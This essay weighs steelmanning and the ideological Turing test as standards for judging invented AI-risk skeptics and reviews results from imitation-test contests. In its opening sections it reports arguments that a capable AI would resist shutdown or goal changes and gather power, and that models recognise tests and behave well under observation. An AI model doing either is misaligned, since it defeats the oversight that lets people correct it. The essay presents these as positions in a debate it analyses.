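# Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test as standards for judging invented skeptics in AI risk dialogues

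## What is an invented skeptic, and what could make one fair?

An invented skeptic is a character in a written dialogue who speaks for people less worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) than the author is. The character raises objections, another character who shares the author's worry answers them, and by the end the skeptic has usually conceded or run out of things to say. Two standards can help judge whether such a character is fair. Steelmanning means presenting the strongest version of the other side's case. A statement of the other side's view passes the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, if people who hold that view would believe one of them wrote it.

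### What the characters argue about

*The Problem*, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put on its website in February 2025, states the worry compactly, and its argument is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI more capable than any human. A system that can carry out long, difficult projects has to keep steering towards some outcome despite obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Having a "goal" here means only this, and does not require feelings or human desires. Developers cannot reliably choose which outcome the system will steer towards. Being shut down or given a new goal would make almost any outcome less likely, so a capable enough system would act to prevent both, and would gather power and resources along the way. Humans would be in its way and would lose. MIRI's research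 leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes a wide split among experts over whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Some of those who find it implausible think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. An author who writes a single skeptic has to decide whose reasons the character will give.

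Much of the argument in the dialogues is about training. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does. Engineers set these weights by gradient descent. The model predicts something, such as the next word of a text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The training program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a small step in that direction. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this on more examples, through trillions of words.

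Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out what behaviour they produce. Kraus was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has also written many of the best-known AI dialogues.

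Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment can fail even when training appears to go well. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Its training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to that spot" equally, and it had learned the wrong one. MIRI uses "ASI alignment" more narrowly, for the harder technical problem of robustly directing AI far more capable than humans at the objectives its makers intend. The two senses are easy to confuse. A helpful, polite chatbot is good evidence of alignment in the broad sense, so a skeptic may be right to cite it, and a worried character may also be right to reply that it shows little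 about the narrow sense.

A corrigible system, as *Absolutist AI* (2023) defines it, allows its creators to make corrections, such as altering its objective or shutting it down. The usual proposal is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, so that it neither presses the button nor disables it, but this has proved extremely hard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition, on which a corrigible system cooperates with correction "despite default incentives for rational agents to resist attempts to shut them down". Someone who doubts that AI systems will have such incentives by default disagrees with part of this definition, so a dialogue that opens with it has settled one of the disputed points before the skeptic speaks. Even *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which favours building corrigibility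 in, warns that whoever controls the updates could turn a system from socially beneficial goals to private ones.

### Three kinds of opponent

Philosophers have written dialogues since Plato, and writers on AI risk took up the form early. Many of their dialogues appear on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk has taken place. The forum's index page, *Dialogue (format)*, describes the genre as fictional conversation between characters with different viewpoints on a nonfictional subject. It lists about sixty posts from 2008 to 2026, though not all are about AI and a few are real conversations. Yudkowsky wrote seventeen of the posts. The longest, his *On Fleshling Safety* (2025), takes about 79 minutes to read.

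The opponents in AI risk dialogues come in three kinds. A named character has the name of a real person or organisation. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), for example, has a speaker called "OpenPhil", after the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A composite character, such as Humbali in the same dialogue, represents a type of opponent rather than anyone in particular. An allegorical figure is an alien, a robot or another creature whose situation parallels ours, such as the machine Trapaucius in *On Fleshling Safety*, who is sure that the soft creatures on a distant planet will be obedient.

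The kind of character affects what a reader can check. Every invented skeptic has, or should have, a reference group: the real people whose view the character represents. For a named character, the group is small and has usually published something, so a reader can compare the lines with the record, and the real person can object. A composite has a less clearly defined group. If a critic complains that nobody believes what Humbali believes, the author can answer that plenty of people do, and neither can easily prove it. With an allegorical figure, the reader first has to work out which real view the alien's view corresponds to. An allegory's author also invents the world and decides how events turn out, and so can use those events, as well as other speakers, to refute the skeptic.

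### One objection, four ways

A straw man is a misstated, weaker version of an opponent's view that someone attacks in place of the real one. A weak man is a view that some opponents do hold, chosen because it is among the weakest on their side. Scott Alexander popularised the distinction in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. His example is an atheist who attacks religion by attacking the Westboro Baptist Church, a group that pickets funerals. The church does hold the views in question, but the atheist has chosen an easy target. *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes Caplan, who describes a scale on which criticising a viewpoint for a foolish position that no adherent holds comes just before criticising it for one that some adherents hold.

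The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), add the hollow man, a silly position that a writer invents entirely and attributes to a real but vaguely defined opponent, often with the words "some say". Composite characters are at greater risk of this than the others, because a name like Humbali can work much as "some say" does.

LessWrong's *Steelmanning* defines the practice as constructing the strongest possible version of a view, whether or not anyone has put it that way. The ideological Turing test measures resemblance instead. LessWrong describes it as pretending to hold an opposing ideology so convincingly that observers cannot reliably tell the pretender from a true believer.

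Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce, yet the humans it produced crave ice cream and Doritos. In the same way, they argue, training an AI to be helpful could produce a system that pursues something else. Kraus objects that the people who train AI can do things that evolution could not. Here are four ways an author might give that objection to a character.

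| Version | What the skeptic says |
|---|---|
| Straw man | "Engineers supervise the training, so an AI can never end up with a goal they didn't choose." |
| Weak man | "If the AI starts to misbehave, the engineers will notice and switch it off." |
| Accurate | "Evolution had no engineers. People who train an AI can pause, see how it is going, try awkward test cases and change things. They also work for companies that need useful products and have to obey the law. So evolution is a doubtful guide to what training will produce, and nobody has yet shown how hard alignment is." |
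| Steelman | "Engineers choose the examples. They can build cases in which the goal they want and a lookalike goal come apart, see which one the system follows, and retrain it. Systems may learn to spot tests, so engineers should also examine the model's internal workings and have other AIs watch it. If abilities grow in steps, each generation goes through all this while it is still too weak to do great harm, and then helps to check the next. To expect catastrophe you must expect every one of these checks to miss the same fault, or a leap in ability that outruns them all." |

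The straw version turns a doubt about an analogy into "never". Kraus calls the case for doom unproven, but he also says it is far too early for skeptics to declare victory and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so a character who says "never" does not represent him. Someone else may well believe the line, and it would represent that person accurately. An author who used it to represent skeptics in general would be presenting a weak man. The right label therefore depends on whom the line is meant to represent as well as on what it says.

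People do say something like the weak version, and a worried character can answer it in two lines. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Neither reply does much against the steelman, which grants that systems may recognise when they are being tested and does not rely on good behaviour alone, so the worried character needs a different argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI weak enough to test safely works "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that succeed on the weak one may fail on the strong one at the first real trial. Kraus answers that they never make clear why the break between the two should be so clean. This seems to be the central disagreement,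 and a dialogue that used only the weak version of the skeptic's argument would never reach it.

The steelman differs somewhat from Kraus's view. Most of its parts appear in his review, including the AI monitors and the use of each generation of AI to make the next one safer, but he presents them separately and with more hedging. Combining them makes the argument stronger but represents his view less accurately. A skeptic who thinks AI systems will never become dangerously capable might not recognise their own view in the steelman, since it assumes that AI systems could.

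### One author, both sides

An invented skeptic is a character in a dialogue whose objections are chosen and worded by the author, who also decides when the skeptic has nothing left to say. In a live debate, an opponent could object that she had been misunderstood, or come back the next day with a better reply. If the character who is worried about AI wins the written argument, this shows that the author can answer the chosen objections as worded, which is useful mostly to readers who had those same objections. It shows little about whether the case for worry would hold up against an actual skeptic, unless the invented one is a good stand-in.

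Newcomers are badly placed to judge whether an invented skeptic is fair. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that a straw man depends on the audience not noticing the misrepresentation, and that the only way to detect it is to know the correct representation. Someone who first meets the case against AI risk in a dialogue has nothing to compare it with. The damage may also last. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post describes an "inoculation effect", in which people who see a terrible argument for an idea defeated are more inclined to doubt the idea later, even when they hear much better arguments for it. If he is right, a reader who has seen a foolish skeptic lose may listen less closely to a good one.

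An invented opponent is not unfair in itself. Aikin and Casey note in *Don't Feed The Trolls* that logic textbooks are full of arguments few sensible people would make, because such examples make it easier for students to learn to spot a fallacy. On their account, inventing or selecting a weak argument becomes a fallacy when a writer uses it to close a discussion too early or to make the other side look incompetent. An author can honestly have a character say "just switch it off", answer it, and move on to a harder objection. The dialogue becomes unfair when the author stops there and implies that skeptics have no better arguments.

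One test of such a character is whether real skeptics would recognise it as one of their own. Authors sometimes manage this with views they reject. William Stoddard, commenting on Caplan's original post at Econlib (2011), gave the example of the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, an avowed Trotskyite whose libertarian characters argue like libertarians. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave two of his novels its Prometheus Award. A novelist has it easier in one respect, because he doesn't have to make the libertarian lose.

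The second question is whether the character makes the best case against the author. In the example above, real skeptics have more reason to recognize their view in the accurate version, but the steelman is harder to answer, so a character can do well on one question and badly on the other. Both questions apply equally when a less worried author invents a believer in AI doom.

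## What does the ideological Turing test measure?

Real skeptics can judge whether a character sounds like one of them, and Caplan's test is a way to ask people that kind of question without telling them who the impostor is. He proposed it on Econlib in June 2011, in reply to the economist and liberal newspaper columnist Paul Krugman. Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because liberals listen to them, but that conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. He said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics get it badly wrong when they try to explain a Keynesian argument, and that conservatives who try to say what liberals want come up with strange theories, such as that liberals like trains because riding them makes people more collectivist.

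Caplan, a libertarian, found Krugman's claim self-congratulatory and doubted that it was true of academics, but he thought Krugman had identified something measurable. One reader, Ben, complained that Caplan's post, which was about stating opponents' views accurately, left out Krugman's opening words, "In my experience with these things", and so made the claim sound bolder than it was.

### The protocol

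In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge converses with a human and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Caplan's Econlib post puts a person who rejects a view in the machine's place:

1. Caplan enters a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who, like him, have doctorates in social science.
2. Liberal readers put questions to the six of them for an hour.
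3. The readers vote on which of the six is not really a liberal.
4. Krugman does the same among five libertarians with doctorates, while libertarian readers ask the questions and vote.

Caplan offered to bet that he and any libertarian with a doctorate from a top-ten programme would each fool more voters than Krugman would.

The result of each session is a detection rate, the share of voters who correctly pick out the impostor. Random guessing would be right one time in six, so a rate near 17% would mean the voters could not tell who the impostor was. Caplan set no pass mark, and his bet only compares two people. If 40% of the liberals spotted him and 60% of the libertarians spotted Krugman, he would win even though both audiences had done far better than chance. One session would be inconclusive even with a large audience, because the voters all read the same answers and a single slip could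 give an impostor away to everybody. A reader, Dan Dostal, also objected that the outcome would depend on the two men's state of mind that day. Running several sessions with different impostors would help.

The voters must not know who wrote what. When Caplan published his own attempt to write as a conservative, Econlib reader Tracy W (2011) pointed out that it was hardly a Turing test, because he had signed it and everyone roughly knew his politics.

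Caplan also argues that intellectuals should compete against intellectuals and entertainers against entertainers, a point he credits to the economist Don Boudreaux. Krugman should therefore not face the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Caplan adds that the two competitors should work in the same field. The novelist Ayn Rand's failure to explain Keynesian economics would be no more informative than Krugman's failure to explain the political philosophy of Robert Nozick. Without these conditions, the test would largely measure education, but they also limit what a result could show. Another reader, Tony W., suspected that Krugman had politicians and pundits in mind, and a contest between professors would not test that claim.

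People who use the test disagree about who should judge it. Caplan has people who hold the view do the judging, whereas Multicore, in the LessWrong entry *Ideological Turing Tests*, refers to outside observers. A judge who shares the impostor's misconceptions will not notice them. One of Caplan's commenters, Eugine_Nier, suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. Similarly, a reader who is worried about AI risk may find an invented skeptic lifelike because they share the writer's misconceptions about skeptics.

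### What the impostor has to get right

In another Econlib post (2011), a week after proposing the test, Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose him as an impostor. He didn't follow the news, so a question about a minor political figure might do so. He thought he was poor at mimicking political moods, particularly ambivalence. He wasn't good at the left's current slang, and said he would find a 1930s liberal easier to imitate. Even a request for arguments, his strength, could expose him, because he might get carried away and argue at length for things that real believers take for granted.

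In full imitation, anything that distinguishes the impostor from a believer counts. A commenter called rpl objected that the test was originally meant to check whether people can state their opponents' beliefs, not whether they share their opponents' interests and feelings. Full imitation can also penalise good arguments. Patheos' *Tell All the Truth, but Tell it Slant* describes how Chris Hallquist, an atheist, tried to pass as a Christian in a contest of this kind. He aimed for the tone of a liberal Christian and avoided making the strongest case he could for Christianity, because he expected that case to rest on an atheist's ideas of what counts as a good reason and so reveal him as an atheist.

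Rob Bensinger describes a more limited version of the test in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). His version requires understanding the substance of a view well enough to describe its holder's beliefs and reasoning correctly, but not imitating their speech patterns or jargon. He argues that people should aim for this rather than steelmanning in most disagreements.

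In the third version, one person restates another's view without pretending to hold it, and the other says whether the restatement is right. A commenter at Econlib described debates at the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, in which each debater interviewed the other and then had to restate the other's position to that person's satisfaction. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, quote a stricter rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the restatement should lead the person who holds the view to say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way".

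Suppose a worried author wants to state the view of Kraus, the reviewer who thinks the case for AI doom is unproven. Full imitation would require her to join a group of people who share his view and answer questions as one of them, getting the jokes and irritations right as well as the arguments. In Bensinger's version, she could write in her own voice, as long as she got Kraus's reasons right and included his worry about even a small chance of extinction. In the last version, she would send Kraus her summary and ask whether he endorsed it.

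Kraus's endorsement of a summary is useful because he knows what he thinks, but he could approve one out of politeness or reject an accurate one because its bluntness annoyed him. Under Dennett's rule, a summary should make the person wish he had put it that way himself. Such a summary improves on what he said, so it may already be partly a steelman.

Brand and colleagues use their own measure, which asks whether people on one side agree with reasons written by an opponent as much as with reasons written by their own side. The raters never guess who wrote what, which avoids the problem of tone, but people can agree with a reason they would never have thought of giving.

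### Passing without understanding, and failing with it

The reasoning behind the test parallels Turing's. Zack Davis argues in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that a machine that can pass as human presumably has a human-like understanding, and an opponent of an idea who can pass as its advocate presumably has an advocate's understanding. The weak point is the assumption that passing shows understanding.

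An ideology is a much narrower subject than human conversation in general. People ask a fairly limited set of questions about it, so a diligent mimic could memorize the answers. Someone preparing to pose as a skeptic of AI risk might read fifty skeptical posts and learn to say that evolution had no engineers, without understanding why anyone thinks that matters. She might sound more fluent than a real skeptic who had read less.

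The natural reply is that judges can ask the mimic something new, such as what would follow if engineers could not tell a well-behaved AI from one that had learned to recognise tests. Memorised answers won't help her much, because she has to know how the parts of the view fit together and which a skeptic would give up first. If she copes with every such question, it is hard to say what understanding she lacks. The objection is therefore strongest against tests that consist of a short written statement, and much weaker against an hour of hostile questions from people who know the subject.

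A related weakness is that judges may treat vocabulary as proof of membership. One reader's one-word comment on Caplan's first post was "Shibboleth", the word in the Bible whose pronunciation exposed members of an enemy tribe. A mimic who understands nothing can pass by using the group's vocabulary, while someone who understands the view perfectly well can fail for using an outsider's word. Bensinger's version addresses the second mistake by ignoring jargon, but it addresses the first only if the judges can avoid being impressed by jargon.

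The economist Daniel Kuehn raised a different doubt in the comments on a later Econlib post (2013). He wrote that a pass may show only that one side is easy to mimic or easy to fool. He also noted that real believers often switch between good arguments and crude rules of thumb, and wondered how anyone should judge an imitation of that. Another commenter, Foobarista, asked whether the impostor should reproduce the case made by a side's intellectuals or the "tribal" talk of its ordinary members. Because these could require quite different performances, the test needs a stated reference group before anyone runs it, and a pass among one set of skeptics might not carry over to another.

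Someone who accepts all this can still defend practising for the test, because people who prepare as if they had to pass will read their opponents more carefully, whether or not anyone votes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, treat the test in roughly this way, as an exercise for reducing hostility towards the other side. This defence seems right, but it does not make the score a better measurement. It also does not justify the common debating move of telling an opponent that she could never pass, which accuses her of misunderstanding without letting anyone check.

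People who understand a view can also fail the test. Cahal, commenting on Caplan's proposal at Econlib, expected anyone arguing for a position they reject to sound unconvinced. Perry, a libertarian who had once been a socialist, said that he could easily set out the socialist arguments but would now have trouble making them persuasive. If the test requires full imitation, both problems count against the impostor. Ignoring tone would solve them but leave out part of the view, which includes what believers find obvious and what they get angry about. A summary can list every argument in the right order and still miss which one they care about.

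### Hannon's account

In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), the philosopher Michael Hannon tries to identify the kind of understanding at stake. He focuses on *verstehen*, a German term for understanding an action from the point of view of the person who performs it. One way to do this is by simulation, in which a person briefly sets aside her own beliefs and desires, imagines having someone else's, and sees what then looks sensible. In Hannon's simplest example, a man wants bread and believes that Waitrose is the best place nearby to buy it, so going there makes sense. To understand a vote for Donald Trump in the same way, one has to identify what the voter found desirable about the choice and see it as good from the voter's standpoint, though one can still think the vote was a mistake.

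This goes further than reciting the voter's opinions, and it raises the question of how anyone can know they have simulated the voter correctly. Hannon offers Caplan's test, which he renames the political Turing test, as a useful but imperfect check. A Democrat who explained that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail. In Hannon's version, the judge is neutral, or perhaps a political adversary, and the candidate may write an essay instead of answering questions.

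He also notes in his paper, without connecting the point to the test, that people do not always know why they hold their views. A person may sincerely give one reason when the main cause is something less flattering, such as self-interest. Adherents who act as judges will recognise the reasons they themselves give, but may reject an accurate description of the other causes. Someone who explained skepticism about AI risk by pointing to skeptics' jobs at AI companies might be right about a few of them and would still fail the test. This is mostly an advantage for a dialogue, because the reader needs to know the skeptics' reasons but not their underlying motives.

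### Is a pass a sign of objectivity?

Caplan's first conclusion from his test was that the ability to pass is "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". His explanation of why he would beat Krugman gives a reason to doubt this. He wrote at Econlib that libertarian economists learn Krugman's worldview as part of their degree, while Krugman has to learn theirs in his spare time. If so, the libertarians would win because their degree required them to study the opposing view. A dogmatist who had studied an opposing view could also pass, and so could a convert who despises the view he used to hold.

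Members of a minority can also learn the majority's views without formal study, by living among people who hold them. A commenter called Ben, an American Jew, was sure for this reason that he could pass as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pass as Jews, though he expected the advantage to be small among people who argue for a living. An economist at a relatively conservative Baptist university guessed in the 2013 Econlib post that its progressive students would do better on the test than those on progressive campuses, for the same reason. Brand and colleagues looked for a minority advantage among vegans and people who refused Covid-19 vaccines and found no evidence of one. Even if the advantage exists, the test can still measure understanding, since the minority may really understand more. But it would be harder to infer objectivity from understanding, because we learn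 more about people's character from a pass when they had no need to learn the opposing view.

Brand and colleagues found that people who passed the test were less inclined to think their opponents ignorant or immoral. On Brexit, though, the gap was slight: 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. People can also think well of their opponents without weighing their evidence fairly.

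Failing the test may support a safer conclusion. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist David Friedman wrote that people who cannot argue the other side about as well as its supporters should not be too confident of their own. He recalled defending the conservative presidential candidate Barry Goldwater in 1964 to a friendly stranger who had plainly never heard the arguments, had no answers ready, and finally asked whether Friedman was joking. Friedman's point is only a reason for caution, and it holds whether the ignorance comes from prejudice or from never having met a Goldwater voter.

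### Does it say anything about who is right?

Caplan's second, bolder conclusion was that a position is less likely to be true if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree, and more likely to be true if people who learn to explain it almost automatically come to agree. He gave free trade as an example of the latter. He acknowledged that this was an imperfect guide, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

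Probability theory shows what the argument needs. Let V be the claim that the view is true, and R the observation that a person who can explain the view rejects it. Then

odds of V after seeing R = odds of V before × P(R if V is true) / P(R if V is false).

Suppose a view is as likely to be true as false, and that 30% of people who understand it would reject it if it were true and 60% would if it were false. One informed rejection then halves the odds that the view is true, lowering its probability from 50% to 33%. But if people reject views out of loyalty or temperament, the two percentages may be nearly equal, and a rejection is then almost no evidence either way. Even ten rejections would add little if they all came from people who learned their politics in the same department.

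Caplan's test cannot measure how often people who understand a view come to accept it. Every impostor rejects the view by design, because anyone who studied it and was persuaded would count as a genuine adherent. A researcher would instead have to teach the view to undecided people and count how many accepted it. Caplan's rule also counts against both views if worried authors can pass as skeptics and skeptics can pass as worried authors, though at most one view can be right about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

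Hannon gives a reason to distrust agreement too. He thinks it is hard to keep empathizing with someone's perspective without coming to see it as somewhat appropriate, and he worries about what this would do to someone trying to understand terrorists. If empathizing with almost any view makes it more attractive, then agreement after careful study is weaker evidence than Caplan supposed. Hannon also quotes the philosopher Olivia Bailey, who warns against the opposite error of deciding that a view makes no sense because you can't imagine holding it. She writes that whether she can imagine her way into another person's attitude "has no bearing" on whether that attitude is correct.

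The test is also a poor measure of how strong a case is. Caplan's standard is to state a view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do, and some proponents argue badly. Adherents who vote on which speakers share their view are judging accuracy, so a faithful copy of a bad argument should pass, and a much better argument may make them suspicious. For example, if the judges were skeptics who really rely on the off switch, the weak man would do well and the steelman might come last.

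## What happened when such tests were run?

Most people who have tried Caplan's test replaced his chat room with short written answers. These are easier to collect than an hour of live conversation, but impostors face no follow-up questions. The best-known trials are the contests between atheists and Christians that the blogger Leah Libresco ran from 2011. Each contestant answered questions twice, once as an atheist and once as a Christian. Readers stated their own position and then rated how likely each author was to be an atheist or a Christian. The contestants were volunteers, and at least one was an ordained pastor (Patheos' *[Turing 2012] Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2013)).

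### Atheists and Christians

In the Christian round of the first contest, 93 Christian readers judged fifteen entries. Libresco, who was then an atheist, convinced 78% of them that she was a Christian, a higher share than any real Christian convinced. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) lists one author as both atheist and Christian. Excluding that entry, the six impostors convinced 49% of the readers on average, and the eight real Christians convinced 59%. Three of the six impostors and seven of the eight Christians convinced more than half of the readers. Libresco became a Catholic the year after the contest, so she may have been less of an outsider than the label "atheist" suggests.

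Another 85 readers, all atheists, judged the same entries and could not tell the Christians from the impostors. On average they believed 55% of the impostors and 53% of the Christians. Only 23% of the Christian readers believed an atheist called Peter, but 48% of the atheist readers did. This fits the suspicion of Caplan's commenter Eugine_Nier that impostors fool their own side more easily. If the same is true of AI risk, praise from worried readers is poor evidence that real skeptics would accept an invented skeptic.

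Caplan voted in that contest too. He wrote on Econlib (2011) that the answers were amazingly credible and that he would not claim more than 80% certainty about any of them. In the atheist round, he treated a mention of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and a long discussion of the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) as a sign of a Christian posing as one. A Christian who knew he was looking for these signs could have mentioned such authors and avoided discussing the problem of evil at length.

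The impostors did worse in the Christian round of 2012. Sincere Christians took the top three places, and between 85% and 88% of Christian readers believed them. The two best atheists reached 68% and 60%, but the next reached only 38%, and Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2013) counts just the first two as winners. Two genuine Christians scored only 35% and 21%, as low as the atheists who failed. Libresco wondered whether this was because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. If so, the readers were partly judging whether an entry matched the kind of Christian they recognised, and a sincere liberal Christian could fail. Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2013) explains that each entry had its own survey link and the number of judges varied, so the scores are not equally reliable.

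Some panels accept fewer entries than others. In the 2013 atheist round, six of the eleven entries convinced more than half of the atheist readers that an atheist had written them, and eight convinced more than half of the Christian readers, according to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013). Some of the eleven entries were sincere, so neither count shows how many impostors passed. A suspicious panel gives lower scores to sincere writers as well as impostors, so an impostor's score means little unless it is compared with the scores the same panel gave sincere writers.

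Writers can even do better as impostors than as themselves. The blogger Ozy ran a similar contest between supporters and opponents of the social justice movement. The winning impostor convinced 85% of readers that he was an opponent, and the runner-up, who reports these results in *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, convinced 75%. Among the sincere entries in favour of social justice, the runner-up's own tied for the one that readers thought most likely to be fake. The runner-up said it had been hurried and too brief.

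### Vegetarians and omnivores

In a 2015 test on LessWrong, judges could not tell sincere statements from those written by impostors. The organiser collected short statements from vegetarians and meat-eaters, some sincere and some by impostors, and randomly selected thirteen. Fifty-three people, 43 from the forum and 10 from a local discussion group, then estimated the probability that each statement was sincere. They were right 51.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On average, they gave the impostors a 59% chance of being sincere and the sincere writers 55%. Vegetarian judges did no better than the others, even on statements in favour of vegetarianism.

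One judge got ten out of twelve right and answered 50% for the thirteenth. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 1.9% of the time, so you would expect about one such score among 53 guessers.

The judges were also overconfident. The organiser's scoring rule gave points for confident correct answers, took away more for confident mistakes, and gave zero to anyone who answered 50% throughout. The average score was −543, and only eight people scored above zero. This was partly because the form allowed only multiples of ten, and some judges said afterwards that they had chosen 40% or 60% to mean they had hardly any idea.

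Two judges' comments may explain why Libresco's Christian readers did better than this. One suggested that diet is easier to fake than religion, because changing one or two opinions (about health, say, or how much a chicken's suffering matters) can turn a meat-eater into a vegetarian, while religion involves a whole outlook. Another pointed out that the LessWrong essays were strange by ordinary standards. Vegetarians elsewhere say that we shouldn't hurt animals. On the forum, according to this judge, they might also propose destroying natural habitats so that wild animals could no longer suffer, while the meat-eaters looked forward to meat grown in test tubes. Both sides already had the forum's habits of argument, so the impostors didn't need to learn them.

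Skeptics of AI risk probably include people of both kinds. Kraus accepts much of the worried side's argument but doubts particular steps in it, so a worried author might imitate him about as easily as a LessWrong meat-eater imitates a vegetarian. Someone who regards the whole subject as science fiction would be harder to imitate, because the author would have to set aside far more than a few premises.

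### Agreement instead of detection

Brand and colleagues ran a much larger study, but they did not ask anyone to identify impostors. They recruited 600 people in equal numbers from both sides of British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

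The study used two standards for passing. Under the absolute standard, a reason written by an outsider passed when someone who held the view rated it 6 or 7. Under the relative standard, it passed when that person rated it at least as high as the average reason written by their own side, with the average rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows how people who held each view rated the reasons for it.

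| Reasons given | Mean rating, written by believers | Mean rating, written by opponents | Opponents' reasons passing, relative mark | Opponents' reasons passing, absolute mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
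| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

Opponents' reasons were rated lower than believers' own in every row, but always by less than one point. The pass rates are harder to interpret. Vegans seem to do very well at stating the case against veganism, but the rating they had to match was low. Meat-eaters gave their own side's reasons 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree" on this scale. A vegan could therefore pass with a reason that left meat-eaters indifferent. The absolute mark has the opposite fault, because it penalises an outsider for stating a reason that believers only half accept.

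Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before anyone rated them, because many writers had slipped into the third person or added an insult. One described vaccine refusers as idiots who expect to become magnetic, and the researchers rewrote this in the first person without the insult. That makes sense for measuring agreement, but Caplan's voters would have caught the writer at once from the original wording. The study is therefore much better evidence of whether people know their opponents' reasons than of whether they could pass for one of them. Nobody edits an invented skeptic's lines this way, and the author can easily let contempt into them.

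Gamba and colleagues asked judges to look for pretenders, people arguing against their own opinion. The 203 participants were students at an American university, and about half of them were pretending. They argued about subjects such as abortion and aid to Ukraine, some in essays and some in a 25-minute anonymous chat. At least three fellow students judged each exchange or pair of essays. Unlike in Caplan's version, the judges did not have to share the opinion that a pretender was imitating.

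A majority of judges rated 102 of the 203 participants as authentic, but this figure does not show how often judges detected pretenders, because it also includes sincere participants. It would be close to half almost regardless of the judges' skill. Each pair contained one pretender and one sincere student, so even judges who picked one of the two at random would pass about half of the participants.

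The study provides better evidence about how posing affects the person who does it. Students who wrote an essay for the other side moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and were still 0.73 away from their starting point at a follow-up two to six weeks later. Students whom judges found authentic did not shift reliably more or less than the others. The group had only 25 students, 13 of whom answered the later survey, so a larger study could easily produce different figures. Still, the direction of the shift casts some doubt on Caplan's idea that a view is more likely to be true if people who learn to explain it come to agree with it. People on both sides moved towards the opposite position after arguing for it, and they cannot all have been moving towards the truth.

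### Imitation games

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have run imitation games for years with a different aim. They want to know whether someone can learn to talk like a member of a group without doing what its members do. In their version, a judge from the group questions a real member and a pretender, then says which is which or admits to not knowing. They summarise the results with an identification ratio:

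identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know".

A ratio of 1 means the judges caught the pretender every time, and a ratio near 0 means they did no better than chance. Collins tried the game after many years of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. He and a real physicist answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins as the physicist, which gives a ratio of (0 − 2) / 9, or about −0.22. The LessWrong vegetarianism test had a ratio of almost exactly zero. In a line-up of six like Caplan's, though, random guessing would give a ratio of −0.67 instead of 0.

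A recent variant is closer to the problem of the named character. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had ten groups of three friends play a game in which one friend questioned the other two by text for up to ten minutes. One of the two answered as themselves, and the other impersonated them. The questioners picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, an identification ratio of 0.13. With so few rounds, this result can't be distinguished from guessing (the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 39% to 73%). Questioners who picked the wrong friend were 72% confident on average.

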